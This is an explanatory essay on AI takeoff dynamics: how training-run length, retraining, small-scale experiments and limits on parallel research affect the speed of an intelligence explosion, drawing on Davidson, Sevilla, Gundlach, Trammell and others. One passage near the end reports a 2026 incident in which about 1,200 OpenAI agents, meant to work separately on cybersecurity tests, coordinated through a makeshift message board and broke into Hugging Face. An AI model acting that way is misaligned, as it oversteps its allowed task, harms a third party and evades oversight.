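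On this analysis, retraining only slightly delays the acceleration. Consider a company whose algorithms start out doubling in efficiency once a month. Without retraining, each stage of progress takes five doublings and half as long as the stage before. The first stage takes five months, the second takes two and a half, and so on, for a total of ten months. If retraining means that each stage needs six doublings, the total is 12 months, or 20% longer.

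Retraining matters more in an aggressive scenario where research speed doubles each time efficiency doubles. With retraining, each stage needs two doublings instead of one, and the total time rises from two months to four.

These totals are finite for the same reason as in the earlier example of ever-shorter runs. If the company trains one model per stage, its runs last 100 days, then 50, then 25, and together they never take more than 200 days. Any minimum run length changes that. The table leaves out research time and counts how many runs the company could finish:

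| Shortest possible run | Runs finished after 200 days | Runs finished after a year |
|---|---|---|
| No minimum | No limit | No limit |
| 10 days | 5 | 21 |
| 30 days | 3 | 9 |
| 100 days (no shortening) | 2 | 3 |

With a ten-day minimum, the company could still train 21 models in the first year, so progress could be extremely fast. But after the fifth run, new models would arrive at a steady rate instead of ever more often.

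The minimum time needed to put a new model to work may depend on testing as well as training. Even if a training run took only a day, a company might need weeks to test the model before trusting it with research.

### What if runs are still long when AI takes over?

Davidson also built a spreadsheet model in which retraining causes a much longer delay. The model starts just after a company has trained the first AI that can do all AI research, using 10²⁹ FLOP over 100 days. Algorithmic efficiency is already doubling about once a month, roughly ten times faster than today. From then on, half the training compute goes to finding better algorithms and half to continually retraining the AI. In a second version without retraining, every new algorithm improves the AI immediately, as a better prompt or tool would.

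Retraining slows progress because the first 100 days of training outweigh later training. By day 60, better algorithms make each new calculation worth four original ones, but the AI's total effective training compute has grown only 1.6-fold. It has grown 2.5-fold by day 100 and 13-fold by day 200. The AI's productivity as a researcher grows at the same rate as that total, so the feedback starts slowly.

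The table gives the number of months until software progress becomes infinite in the model. Real progress would reach some other limit first. *N* is the number of times efficiency must double before the pace of software progress doubles, ignoring retraining.

| N | Without retraining | With retraining, first run 100 days | With retraining, first run 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 27 months | 16 months |
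| 3 | 5 months | 16 months | 10 months |
| 2 | 3 months | 10 months | – |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 4.6 months | 3.2 months |

A heading in Davidson's note instead describes N as the number of times capabilities double each time cumulative research doubles. That can't be right, because a larger N would then make the explosion faster, but in his results a larger N makes it slower.

Retraining makes the explosion take at least three times as long if the first run lasts 100 days, and 2 to 2.5 times as long if it lasts 30 days. The simpler analysis, which replaces N with N + 1, gives only 1.2 to 1.7 times as long for the same values.

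The two methods give different results because they assume different run lengths at the point when research is ten times faster. In the simpler analysis, the company shortens its runs as research speeds up, so by then they would have shrunk from 100 days to about ten. The spreadsheet starts with research already ten times faster and the run still at its full length. Davidson concludes that retraining causes a longer delay if automation arrives suddenly than if companies have time to shorten their runs first.

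He thinks an explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months unless runs are shorter by the time it begins or the fast loops bring large gains. The spreadsheet leaves out more efficient ways to run the AI and improvements from further training, and he accepts that these could allow a very fast takeoff without a new large run. But his median estimate for N is 5, which is higher than any value in the table. With a 100-day first run, his central case would therefore take more than 27 months.

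### How long should a run be?

Whether companies will shorten their runs in time depends partly on whether they have a reason to. If a company wants its model ready by a certain date, starting training earlier lets its chips do more calculations, but it has to use older algorithms.

Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, worked out the best compromise. In a simplified version of their argument, the company has a fixed set of chips and can't change its algorithms once the run has started. Let *L* be the length of the run in years and *g* the yearly growth rate of algorithmic efficiency. A run that ends on the fixed date has effective compute proportional to

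L × e^(−gL)

The L stands for the extra calculations in a longer run, and e^(−gL) for the efficiency lost by starting earlier. Starting one day earlier raises the number of calculations by a fraction 1/L of a day and lowers efficiency by a fraction g of a day, with both measured in years. It is worth starting earlier as long as 1/L is larger than g, so the best length is

L = 1/g

Because growth is continuous, g is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. If efficiency triples every year, g is ln 3, or about 1.1, and the best run lasts 0.91 years. The table also shows how a three-month run would compare with a run of the best length:

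| Growth in efficiency | g | Best run length | Effective compute of a three-month run, relative to the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× a year | 1.1 | 11 months | 57% |
| 10× a year | 2.3 | 5 months | 88% |
| 2× a month | 8.3 | 1.4 months | 71% |

When efficiency grows twice as fast, the best length for a training run halves. A company that wants the best model on a given date would therefore shorten its runs as research speeds up, as Davidson assumes.

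But companies' training runs already last only about three months, well below the current best length of 11 months. Companies would have no reason to shorten them further until g reached 4, when efficiency would be doubling about every two months, roughly 3.6 times as fast as tripling each year.

With monthly doubling, the starting point of Davidson's spreadsheet, the best run would last about 44 days. A company that had followed the formula all along would fall between his 100-day and 30-day cases, closer to the 30-day one. Retraining would still make the explosion take more than twice as long, unless the fast loops produced very large gains.

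The original calculation also includes improvements in chips, since a company that waits can buy faster ones. Counting only those improvements, Sevilla and colleagues put the best run length at about 3.6 years. Adding the growth in algorithmic efficiency that OpenAI measured for image recognition shortened it to 1.2 years. Epoch AI has since repeated the calculation with newer figures, in which each year algorithmic efficiency triples and chip performance for the same money improves 1.35-fold. Its estimate is 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2. If the stock of chips is fixed, only the growth in algorithmic efficiency counts.

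Real companies rarely have a fixed release date, but Sevilla and colleagues reply that many companies start runs at different times, so in any quarter the model with the most compute will come from the company whose run was closest to the best length. This makes the formula more useful as an upper limit on run length than as a prediction. Companies have several reasons to stop well short of that limit. They cannot be sure how fast chips and algorithms will improve, so they may not want to commit their computers to one project for a year. Long runs also break down. Hardware failures kept Meta from training its model OPT for more than a day or two at a time.

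A company that could improve its recipe during the run would have less reason to delay the start. The same is true if it could add new chips during the run. When Sevilla and colleagues assumed that a company with a growing budget could do this, the best run length rose from 6.5 months to 10.2.

The formula also leaves out the benefit of having a model sooner if it will help develop its successor. That benefit favours runs shorter than 1/g. Without it, shortening runs gains little. Even at monthly doubling, a three-month run loses only 29% of the effective compute it could have had, which researchers would make up in about two weeks.

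### Saving improvements for fewer runs

A company can also keep its training runs at three months but start them less often. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every month, each model has 8 times the effective compute of the last when a new run starts every three months, and 64 times when one starts every six months. Over six months the two schedules bring the same improvement, because two successive 8-fold gains multiply to 64.

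The company with the rarer runs spends more of that time using an old model. The table assumes that each run takes three months and uses the best algorithms known when it starts:

| | New run every 3 months | New run every 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Gain per model | 8× | 64× |
| Gain over six months | 64× | 64× |
| Age of the algorithms behind the current model | 3 to 6 months | 3 to 9 months |
| Efficiency gains the current model lacks | 8× to 64× | 8× to 512× |

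The age of the model hardly matters if people do the research, but if the model does it, an older one finds improvements more slowly, so efficiency will no longer double every month on both schedules.

The algorithms behind the current model are on average six months old with the rarer runs and four and a half months old with the more frequent ones. At one doubling a month, the extra month and a half reduces effective compute by a factor of 2.8. In Davidson's spreadsheet, where productivity is proportional to effective compute, the rarer runs would typically make the AI researchers 2.8 times less productive. If it took ten times the effective compute to double their productivity, they would be only 1.4 times less productive.

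Rarer runs also free up chips. Suppose each run uses 40% of the company's chips for three months. If runs are back to back, 60% of its compute is left for everything else. If a run starts every six months, an average of 80% is left, which is a third more. Whether that makes up for having less capable researchers depends on how scarce compute is, and the estimates of that discussed earlier vary widely.

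The wait for a new model matters less if the company can improve its current one in the meantime. Better prompts and tools help, and so can further training, even for a very large model. In August 2026, Anthropic reported a test in which Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve the safety of an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of the usual training against deception and similar failures. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 methods in 60 hours. The best used just over 2,000 training examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on safety tests, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic had released.

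The test measured behaviour, not research ability, and Anthropic did not check whether the gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. But the test suggests that companies can make some improvements to a large model in days and leave the next training run for improvements that need training from scratch.

### Do small experiments predict large runs?

A company that trains a large model only twice a year has few chances to find out what works at full size. It has to choose most of its improvements based on small experiments, and it will lose months if it chooses badly.

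In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace the sources of past gains in algorithmic efficiency. An earlier estimate put the total gain for language models at 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. The team trained small models with and without some of the period's main innovations and found a combined gain of less than 10-fold. Adding other researchers' estimates for improvements the team hadn't tested still left the total below 100-fold.

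Much of the missing gain seems to appear only in larger models. The biggest change of the period was the switch from LSTMs, an older type of neural network, to transformers, the design behind today's language models. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Gundlach and colleagues extend this trend to the scale of notable models in 2023 and estimate that, at that scale, even the first widely used transformers were about 352 times as efficient as LSTMs.

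Later refinements to the transformer, by contrast, gave the same gain at every size in the experiments. Small tests were therefore a good guide to most of the changes, but they greatly understated the gain from the most important one. A company that ranked ideas by their results on small models could reject an advance as important as the transformer because it looked no better than a minor adjustment at that size. Gundlach and colleagues also raise the possibility that an algorithm could make small models worse and large ones better.

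The 352-fold figure is less certain than the pattern. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, so the estimate extrapolates far beyond the data. It also depends on how well the researchers tuned the LSTMs, since much less is known about training those at scale. The study stops in 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning, which has since become much more important.

Small experiments can also mislead researchers about how to use a large budget. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI published a rule for dividing training compute between a bigger model and more data. The rule allotted too little data to large models, partly because the experiments behind it were too small. The correction, known as Chinchilla scaling after the model that demonstrated it, came in 2022. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it made training about 3.7 times as efficient at the scale of 2023.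 *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* suggests that the correction may have been delayed partly because the mistake didn't matter much until training runs became very large.

Another problem with saving up many improvements is that they can overlap. Gundlach and colleagues got a 21.7-fold gain when they measured each innovation separately and multiplied the results, but only 7.9-fold when they put the same innovations into one model. A company that has saved up what it calculates to be a 64-fold improvement may therefore get much less in the finished model.

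### Can automated researchers find methods that transfer?

AI agents can run far more small experiments than people can, so it matters even more whether small-scale results hold in large models. The earlier example, in which Claude agents helped a weak model supervise a stronger one, is a useful test. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used models with half a billion and four billion parameters because each training run at those sizes took less than two hours.

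When the researchers moved the agents' two best methods from chat to other subjects, the results transferred only partly. One method closed 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on coding, while the other closed 75% on mathematics but made coding worse, according to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026).

The researchers then tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training systems. The method improved the score by half a point, which could have been chance. It had closed 78% of the gap on the small models, a strong result but not the agents' best, although Anthropic's summary describes the method as the most effective.

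Wen and colleagues don't think the method is bound to fail on large models. It relies on the stronger model having clear preferences between pairs of answers, and Sonnet 4's preferences on the new data were too weak. They tried only one simple way of measuring those preferences. The trial changed the data and the training system as well as the model, so we can't tell from it how much of the failure was due to size.

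A follow-up had more success with a smaller increase in model size. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents ten problems, including deception and flattery. For each problem, the agents trained a model of roughly two to seven billion parameters for about 30 minutes at a time. The researchers then applied the most promising method for each problem to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and it still helped in all ten cases.

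The agents had to improve on three to five benchmarks at once, and a method scored zero if it did not improve every benchmark. When Chen and colleagues let agents work towards only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. Some failures to transfer may therefore be due to narrow tests rather than small models.

These methods all trained an existing model further, so they are only indirect evidence about changes to training runs that start from scratch. Muon and the Olmo 3 recipe, both described earlier, are more direct examples of methods that developers worked out on small models and then used on larger ones.

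A company can also test its ideas on models of intermediate size. If it scales data in proportion to parameters, as the Chinchilla correction recommends, a model a fifth of the size needs about a twenty-fifth of the compute. For a 100-day run, testing one complete recipe at that size would take four days on the same chips, but testing ten changes separately would take 40. The trials might still miss a gain that appears only at full size.

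### What if better algorithms need bigger runs?

Shortening runs is also harder when efficiency gains depend on scale. Davidson's analysis assumes that doubling efficiency makes it possible to train an equally good model with half the compute. On a fixed stock of chips, a shorter run uses less compute, so a method that works best in large runs will lose some of its advantage.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with two simple formulas. Let *A* be the quality of the algorithms, *T* the training compute and *C* the capability of the model. The usual assumption is

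C = A × T

In their extreme alternative, better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to take advantage of them:

C = min(A, T) × T

Here min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. Suppose both start at 100, so that C is 10,000 under either formula, and researchers then raise A to 200. Under the usual formula, the company can halve T to 50 and C stays at 10,000. Under the alternative, C stays at 10,000 if the company leaves T at 100, but falls to 2,500 if it cuts T to 50. In that case, better algorithms would improve the model only if the company also had more compute, and they would not make up for a shorter run at all.

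Efficiency gains probably depend only partly on scale, since Gundlach and colleagues found several improvements that helped about equally at every size. But even partial dependence would mean that halving the length of a run takes more than one doubling of efficiency, so retraining would delay an intelligence explosion by more than Davidson's analysis suggests.

It would also affect estimates of how fast algorithms improve. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a company that trains ever larger transformers of the same design. Measured against LSTMs, its algorithms seem to become 63% more efficient every year, although they have not changed. If part of the historical tripling comes from larger runs in this way, algorithmic efficiency would grow more slowly once compute stopped growing, and the best run length, 1/g, would be longer.

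Cunningham and colleagues reply that researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because companies kept paying for larger runs. Under a fixed compute budget, people or AI systems would have a reason to look for methods that make better use of small runs, as academic researchers already do to some extent.

The NanoGPT speedrun gives this reply some support, since its 33-fold gain on one small model equals roughly sixfold a year. But much of that gain came from easy early improvements. AI companies have had much less reason to work this hard at getting more from a fixed budget when training frontier models, because they have kept buying more chips.

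## Do parallel training runs and parallel researchers remove the limit?

A company can also keep several full-length training runs going at once. Starting a three-month run every month triples *throughput*, the number of models finished per year, but doesn't change the *delay* between choosing a recipe and having the resulting model.

If a company starts a training run every month for a year, the longest chain in which each model helps to build the next has only four models, such as those whose runs start in January, April, July and October. Training one model at a time would produce a chain just as long.

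Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time around a feedback loop its generation time. In Ord's example, a microphone is 30 metres from a speaker, so the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel back and the volume rises in steps of that length. Adding microphones at the same distance would make each step louder but would not make the next step come sooner.

### Three runs on the same chips

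If the company has no extra chips, three simultaneous runs have to share, so each model gets a third of the training compute. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, each model is only about as good as a full-size one trained with year-old algorithms. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses a faster estimate, in which efficiency doubles every 4.5 months. At that pace, each model is about seven months behind.

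The company could get equally small models just as often by training them one at a time, for a month each, on all its chips:

| Schedule | Models per year | Compute per model | Age of the algorithms behind the current model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One three-month run at a time | 4 | 1 | 3 to 6 months |
| Three staggered three-month runs | 12 | ⅓ | 3 to 4 months |
| One one-month run at a time | 12 | ⅓ | 1 to 2 months |

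Staggered runs make sense on fixed hardware only if a single run cannot use all the chips efficiently. Even compared with ordinary three-month runs, they make the current model's algorithms just one month newer on average. Algorithmic efficiency would have to more than triple every month to make up for losing two thirds of each run's compute.

Extra chips would remove the loss but leave most of the delay. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) represents a delay of this kind by making research depend on the model of ℓ months earlier. In a simple version, where A is algorithmic efficiency and k is a constant,

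rate of progress at time t = k × A(t − ℓ)

Suppose k is large enough that efficiency would double every month if ℓ were zero, ℓ varies as in the last column of the table, and every model gets full training compute. With one three-month run at a time, efficiency eventually doubles every 2.9 months. Three staggered runs shorten this to 2.6 months, and one-month runs shorten it to 1.8 months. These figures are illustrative, but they show that tripling throughput helps little when the delay stays almost the same.

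A company can still use parallel runs to try different recipes. Some gains appear only in large models, so a company that trains three full-size models at once can learn three times as much about what works at that scale. This may increase the gain from each generation of models, although the company still has to wait for the results before training the next one.

### Research during a run

The premise that research and training take turns fails to the extent that researchers can prepare the next model while the current one trains. They can collect data and test ideas on small models during the run, but they need the finished model to find out how the new recipe behaves at full size and to use it as a research assistant.

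Let *R* be the time that research for one model takes, *T* the length of a run and *d* the share of the research that cannot start until the previous run has finished. If the company trains one model at a time, the cycle lasts

max(R, T + dR)

When d is 1, research and training take turns and the cycle is T + R. When d is 0, they overlap fully. With a three-month run and nine months of research at today's speed, the cycle lengths in months are:

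| Share of research that must wait | Today | Research 3× faster | Research 100× faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| One third | 9 | 4 | 3.03 |
| All | 12 | 6 | 3.09 |

Overlapping research with training matters a lot while they take similar amounts of time. Once research is very fast, the company is waiting for the training run whether or not the two overlap.

The formula assumes that the company has chips to spare for research during a run. If training uses all of them, all experiments stop until the run ends, including those that don't need the new model. Discoveries also take time to reach users, even when research and training overlap. An idea found the day after a run begins has to wait almost three months for the next run, then another three for that run to finish, unless the company can add it to a run in progress or to an existing model.

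### Gustafson's reply to Amdahl

A weather office that buys a computer with 100 times as many processors probably wants a more detailed forecast by the same deadline, not the same forecast in a hundredth of the time. John Gustafson, a computer scientist at Sandia National Laboratories, based a 1988 reply to Amdahl on this point. He and his colleagues had achieved speedups of more than 1,000 times on 1,024 processors by enlarging their problems to suit the machine.

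Gustafson's formula starts from the large computer. Suppose a job takes it one unit of time, of which it spends a share *q* on work that its *N* processors divide among themselves. A single processor would need qN units for that work and the same 1 − q for the rest, so the speedup is

S = (1 − q) + qN

With q at 0.75 and 100 processors, Gustafson's formula gives a speedup of about 75 times, while Amdahl's formula with p at 0.75 gives only 3.9. The results differ because Gustafson made the job larger. A single processor would spend 99.7% of its time on the parallel part of that larger job, and using that fraction as p in Amdahl's formula also gives a speedup of about 75.

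AI companies have behaved much as Gustafson would expect. For example, xAI used its extra chips to train Grok 3, a much larger model than GPT-4, in about the same time, rather than training a model similar to GPT-4 in days.

Researchers could do the same. If research becomes 100 times faster, a company could keep its 12-month cycle and fit 900 months' worth of research into nine. Including the three-month training run, each cycle would then contain about 75 times as much work, as in Gustafson's formula. But if the fast loops run into diminishing returns, 75 times the work will bring much less than 75 times the progress.

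The weather office also has less reason to hurry. It can use all its extra computing power to add detail, and today's forecast doesn't help build a better computer for tomorrow's. In AI research, finishing sooner matters because the new model could speed up the work that follows. A company that uses all its extra speed to do more research per cycle gets a better model but waits just as long to use it.

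### How many researchers can work at once?

The extra research would come from millions of AI researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one benchmark, AI models produced about 500,000 tokens on research tasks that take a human up to a working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. The estimate ranges from 2 million to 200 million and assumes that AI with expert ability will cost no more to run than today's systems.

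Standard growth models assume that research speed is proportional to the number of researchers raised to a constant power, λ. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) sets λ at ¾ in a calculation about the whole economy. If AI research followed the same rule, going from 2,000 researchers to 20 million would make it 1,000 times faster. Another 10,000-fold increase would make it a million times faster than with 2,000, and the formula has no upper limit.

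In the July 2026 summary of his paper *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, Trammell argues that adding researchers cannot speed up R&D without limit. He imagines trying to double a robot factory's productivity within ten minutes. No number of today's engineers could do it, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. Two teams that do the same research also achieve little more than one, since a second copy of a discovery is mostly worthless.

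Both problems appear in a simple example. Suppose there are 100 equally promising ideas, each takes a day to test, and each AI agent picks one at random. Ten agents would test about 9.6 different ideas on average, and 100 agents would test about 63. With perfect coordination, 100 agents would test all 100. A thousand agents could do no better in that first round. If the next set of ideas depends on the results, all the agents have to wait a day before starting the second round.

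The wait comes from serial depth. In theory, a company could avoid the wait by building every possible model at once and keeping the best. Trammell points out that even if each parameter were a single bit, a model with 10 trillion parameters would have 2^(10 trillion) possible versions, far too many to store.

AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* also expected that the time experiments take would limit progress, even with abundant AI labour. They suggested that AI progress might be 2 to 20 times faster overall, but they were highly uncertain.

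Making researchers faster can avoid coordination problems that adding more researchers cannot. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* compares a normal AI company, which has 4,000 researchers and a year to work, with a slow one that has 800 researchers and a week. The slow company has as many person-weeks as a team of about 15 working for a year, but far less time to learn from one result before choosing the next experiment. An AI that thinks 50 times as fast as a human can do the thinking for many more rounds of experiments in a week, but the experiments themselves still take as long as their calculations require.

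### Trammell's three cases

The number of researchers who can usefully work at once isn't fixed. Trammell uses *parallelization technology* for anything that helps people or AI systems divide research, share results and combine their work. A simulator that lets engineers test many factory designs at once is one example, and Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of agents is another. Effective research is then limited by whichever is scarcer:

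effective research = min(research inputs, parallelization technology)

Trammell thinks a shortage of research inputs has usually been the tighter limit. Automation could reverse this, because the number of AI researchers might grow much faster than anyone's ability to organise them.

If parallelization technology keeps up with the number of researchers, his model gives the same result as the standard one. If it falls behind but still improves fast enough for progress to accelerate, an intelligence explosion still happens, but more slowly. In the least explosive of his three cases, the technology improves only enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth. Automation may then raise the growth rate, but the rate does not keep rising.

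An equation that Chan and colleagues use shows how the cases differ. They write the growth of software quality, A, as

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

where *E* is effective research labour and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. On a fixed stock of chips, they let E grow in proportion to A. To add Trammell's limit, let parallelization technology be the scarcer input from the start and grow in proportion to A^m. The growth rate of A then depends on A^(mλ − β).

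Chan and colleagues average estimates from three areas of AI research to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months. The values of m below are illustrative:

| m | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time until progress is 10 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no added delay) | 76% | 17 months |
| 0.85 (slower explosion) | 88% | 35 months |
| 0.72 (steady growth) | 100% | Never |

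In this example, a modest shortfall in parallelization technology doubles the time, and a somewhat larger one prevents any acceleration. If m were lower still, progress would slow down.

The starting estimates only weakly support any particular row. A λ above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress, which is hard to reconcile with researchers duplicating each other's work. Chan and colleagues warn that compute was also growing rapidly when the underlying data were collected, so more chips may explain some of the apparent return to research. Citing Trammell's paper, they also warn that nobody has tested these growth models with anything like the number of researchers an explosion would involve.

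### What might make AI researchers easier to coordinate

A new copy of an AI researcher can start with everything an existing copy knows, while a new human researcher needs years of education and time to learn how a company works. The copy can read the team's code and experiment logs directly. Trammell therefore expects a large one-time jump in how many researchers can usefully work together when AI takes over from people. The jump would raise the limit without removing it, so a fast-growing AI workforce could reach it again.

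Identical copies may also have the same blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. In the example with 100 ideas, agents that all preferred the same idea would do much worse than agents choosing at random. He considers this lack of variety a severe limitation of current models but expects that developers could eventually train AI teams to think more diversely than human teams.

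He also describes gains that don't depend on adding researchers. AI systems may get better at choosing research projects much faster than people can. Unlike human employees, they presumably won't leave to found a competitor, and some economic models imply that their staying would help technology advance.

### Evidence from teams of agents

Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making NanoGPT train faster, and measuring how far each group gets in a fixed time. At some point, extra agents would mostly repeat one another's work or spend their time coordinating. Researchers could then give the agents better coordination tools and see how far that point moves.

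Such an experiment would have to distinguish losses caused by working in parallel from the effect of the problem getting harder. One way would be to compare one agent working for 64 days with 64 agents working for one day, giving each agent the same number of chips while it works. Both would use the same total labour and compute, so a worse result from the group would reflect the loss from working in parallel. If the 64 agents had to share one agent's chips, a shortage of compute could also make their result worse.

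Nobody seems to have published this experiment yet. METR came closest with its NanoGPT trials, but it gave each AI a larger budget instead of having more agents work together. It found that gains grew roughly with the logarithm of spending, which doesn't show how a hundred agents would perform together.

*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* compares ways to organise a team and reports modest gains, which suggest that organisation matters. The comparison does not show how performance changes as the team grows.

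Much larger groups of agents can coordinate, at least for some purposes. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in 2026 in which roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests separately. Instead, the agents set up a makeshift message board, used it to coordinate, and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. They had no software designed for teamwork. But we can't tell from this incident whether a smaller group would have done as well, and breaking into a computer system may be easier to divide up than research.

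Trammell's paper also proposes studying the history of the NanoGPT speedrun. If its improvements work equally well in any order, separate teams could have discovered them at the same time. If many work only when combined with earlier ones, people probably had to find them in sequence.

Improvements can also overlap, as Gundlach and colleagues found. Overlap would reduce the benefit of working in parallel, though it would not force researchers to work in sequence. Two teams could each find an improvement on the same day, but using both in the next training run might help little more than using one.

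## How do takeoff models represent the loops?

A *takeoff model* is a quantitative model of how fast AI capabilities grow once AI does much of the research. Long training runs can slow progress in such a model only if the modeller includes them. If better software improves the AI researchers as soon as it is found, every improvement works like a better prompt, with no training run needed, and the model has no slow loop.

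Of six models published between 2023 and 2026, at least two leave out the slow loop in this way. All six account for scarce compute in some form.

### Models that update AI's abilities at every step

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, asks how long it will take to get from AI that could automate 20% of the world's cognitive tasks (weighted by their economic value in 2020) to AI that could automate all of them. His best guess is that training the second kind of AI takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training the first, though he considers anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible.

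He then simulates how quickly the effective compute of the largest training run grows:

effective compute = software × calculations per dollar × dollars spent

At each step, the simulation calculates this product and uses it to look up the share of tasks that AI could automate. That share determines how much software and chips improve and how much spending grows before the next step.

Davidson's model treats the largest training run as a number that changes continuously, with no start or end date. If algorithms become twice as efficient in a week, the company has an AI trained with twice the effective compute by the end of it. Davidson acknowledges that he leaves out delays in training and deploying AI, and he lists the need to repeat months-long training runs as a possible bottleneck. His personal forecast is about 30% slower than the simulation, partly to allow for delays in putting AI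 to work on research.

The tasks that AI cannot yet do limit the speedup, as in Amdahl's law. If AI takes over half the tasks in research, Davidson expects the pace to at least double. The maximum speedup follows from the formula that Tadepalli uses, but with an elasticity of substitution of ⅔ instead of ½. This gives the cube of Amdahl's limit, or 8 times for half the tasks.

Compute for experiments is a separate input that neither people nor AI can fully replace, so a shortage can hold back software progress. But the total supply of compute grows during the simulation. Many takeoffs that last less than a year happen because companies quickly move more of the world's chips to a single training run, which would not be possible in a software intelligence explosion on fixed hardware.

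With Davidson's best-guess inputs, takeoff lasts about five years. Without any help from AI, it would last about 12. Across 10,000 simulations with different inputs, the median is 2.9 years, and the middle 80% of results run from 0.8 to 12.5 years. These figures are about what AI could do. His full *Takeoff speeds report* distinguishes this from AI's effect on the world, which regulation or caution could delay for much longer.

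GATE, a model from Epoch AI, has a similar structure, according to a summary in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). GATE divides software and hardware research into many tasks and estimates how much effective compute separates 20% automation from full automation. The speed of software improvement depends on the share of tasks automated, the compute for experiments and the compute for running AI. Effective compute is software efficiency multiplied by training compute, as in Davidson's model. The summary doesn't give the length of a training run. With its median inputs, GATE predicts artificial general intelligence in 2034.

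### Training time inside the starting speed

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, begin their simulation at the point where AI can already do all AI research. They define this as AI that could replace each researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. Compute stays fixed from then on, and software improves according to

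dS/dt = a × R^λ × S^(1−β), with R = L^α × C^(1−α)

Here *S* is the quality of the software, *L* is research labour, *C* is compute for experiments, and *a* is a constant. As in the earlier growth equations, λ accounts for researchers getting in each other's way, and β for improvements getting harder to find. Because AI does the research, *L* grows in proportion to *S* at every moment, so a better algorithm immediately makes the AI researchers more productive.

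The formula for R is the Cobb-Douglas function from the earlier comparison of labour and compute. In this model, a fixed supply of compute slows research but doesn't cap its speed. With the median values, α = 0.5 and λ = 0.6, cutting compute to a tenth would halve the pace of software progress. AI researchers surveyed for the AI 2027 forecast estimated a similar slowdown, 40%.

The starting speed matters a great deal. Davidson and Houlden assume that software progress immediately becomes between 2 and 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. Their formula alone would give about 15, the product of a factor of 2.8 from having 30 times as many researchers and a factor of 5.5 from each one thinking 30 times as fast. They chose a lower median partly because weaker AI systems would already have found some of the easy improvements.

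They also say that this starting speed already accounts for the time it takes to train new models. Amdahl's limit would therefore appear in their simulation as a low starting speed. If a training run of fixed length limited software progress to 4 times its former pace, three quarters of their range of starting speeds would be too high.

After the initial jump, progress speeds up or slows down depending on the return on research, which is the number of times software doubles when total research effort doubles. If the return is above 1, each doubling of software takes less time than the last. Davidson and Houlden's median is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They assume the return falls steadily as software approaches its ultimate limits, which they place 6 to 16 years' worth of progress away, at recent rates.

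They estimate a 57% chance that at least three years of AI progress would happen within one year, and an 18% chance of at least ten. A year of AI progress means the combined progress from software and compute in one year at recent rates. They attribute half of recent progress to software, so three years of AI progress requires six years of software progress.

We can see where the three years come from by working through their equations with the median inputs. Software has recently doubled about every three months on their measure, so an 8-fold speedup means a doubling every 11 days. The pace rises to about 9.3 times the old one, then falls as the return on research drops below 1. After a year, software has doubled about 26 times, which is 6.5 years of software progress and 3.25 years of AI progress. If the pace had stayed at 8 times the old one, the year would have brought four years of AI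 progress.

In the median case, the starting speed accounts for almost all of the result, and AI improving itself adds little. This feedback matters much more in the simulations that reach ten years of progress, where returns stay high for longer and the limits of software are further away.

Davidson and Houlden also tried a version with retraining. It uses the rule from Davidson's simpler analysis that training runs must halve in length each time the pace of progress doubles. The chance of three years of progress in one year was 57% with retraining and 56% without it. The chance of ten years of progress in one year was 19% with retraining and 17% without it.

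It seems odd that retraining would make rapid progress slightly more likely. One explanation is that the rule also lets companies lengthen their runs again when progress slows, and the better models they train soften the slowdown. Differences this small could also be chance. This version has no minimum run length, so it cannot show what would happen if runs stayed at three months.

### Models built on milestones

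The AI 2027 forecast divides the time each step would take humans alone by the progress multipliers described earlier, and has no equation for software quality. Davidson and Houlden summarise its median forecast as eight months from a superhuman coder to a superintelligent AI researcher, and five more months to superintelligence in every field.

They very roughly estimate that the first eight months would bring six years' worth of AI progress at recent rates, and the full 13 months about ten years' worth. Their own simulation gives about a 20% chance of an explosion faster than this.

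The time people would need to get from one milestone to the next includes training runs. Dividing all of that time by the multiplier therefore shortens the runs too, unless the forecasters allowed for them when choosing the multiplier. They did allow for scarce compute, for example by asking how much of it better researchers could save by running smaller experiments and setting better priorities.

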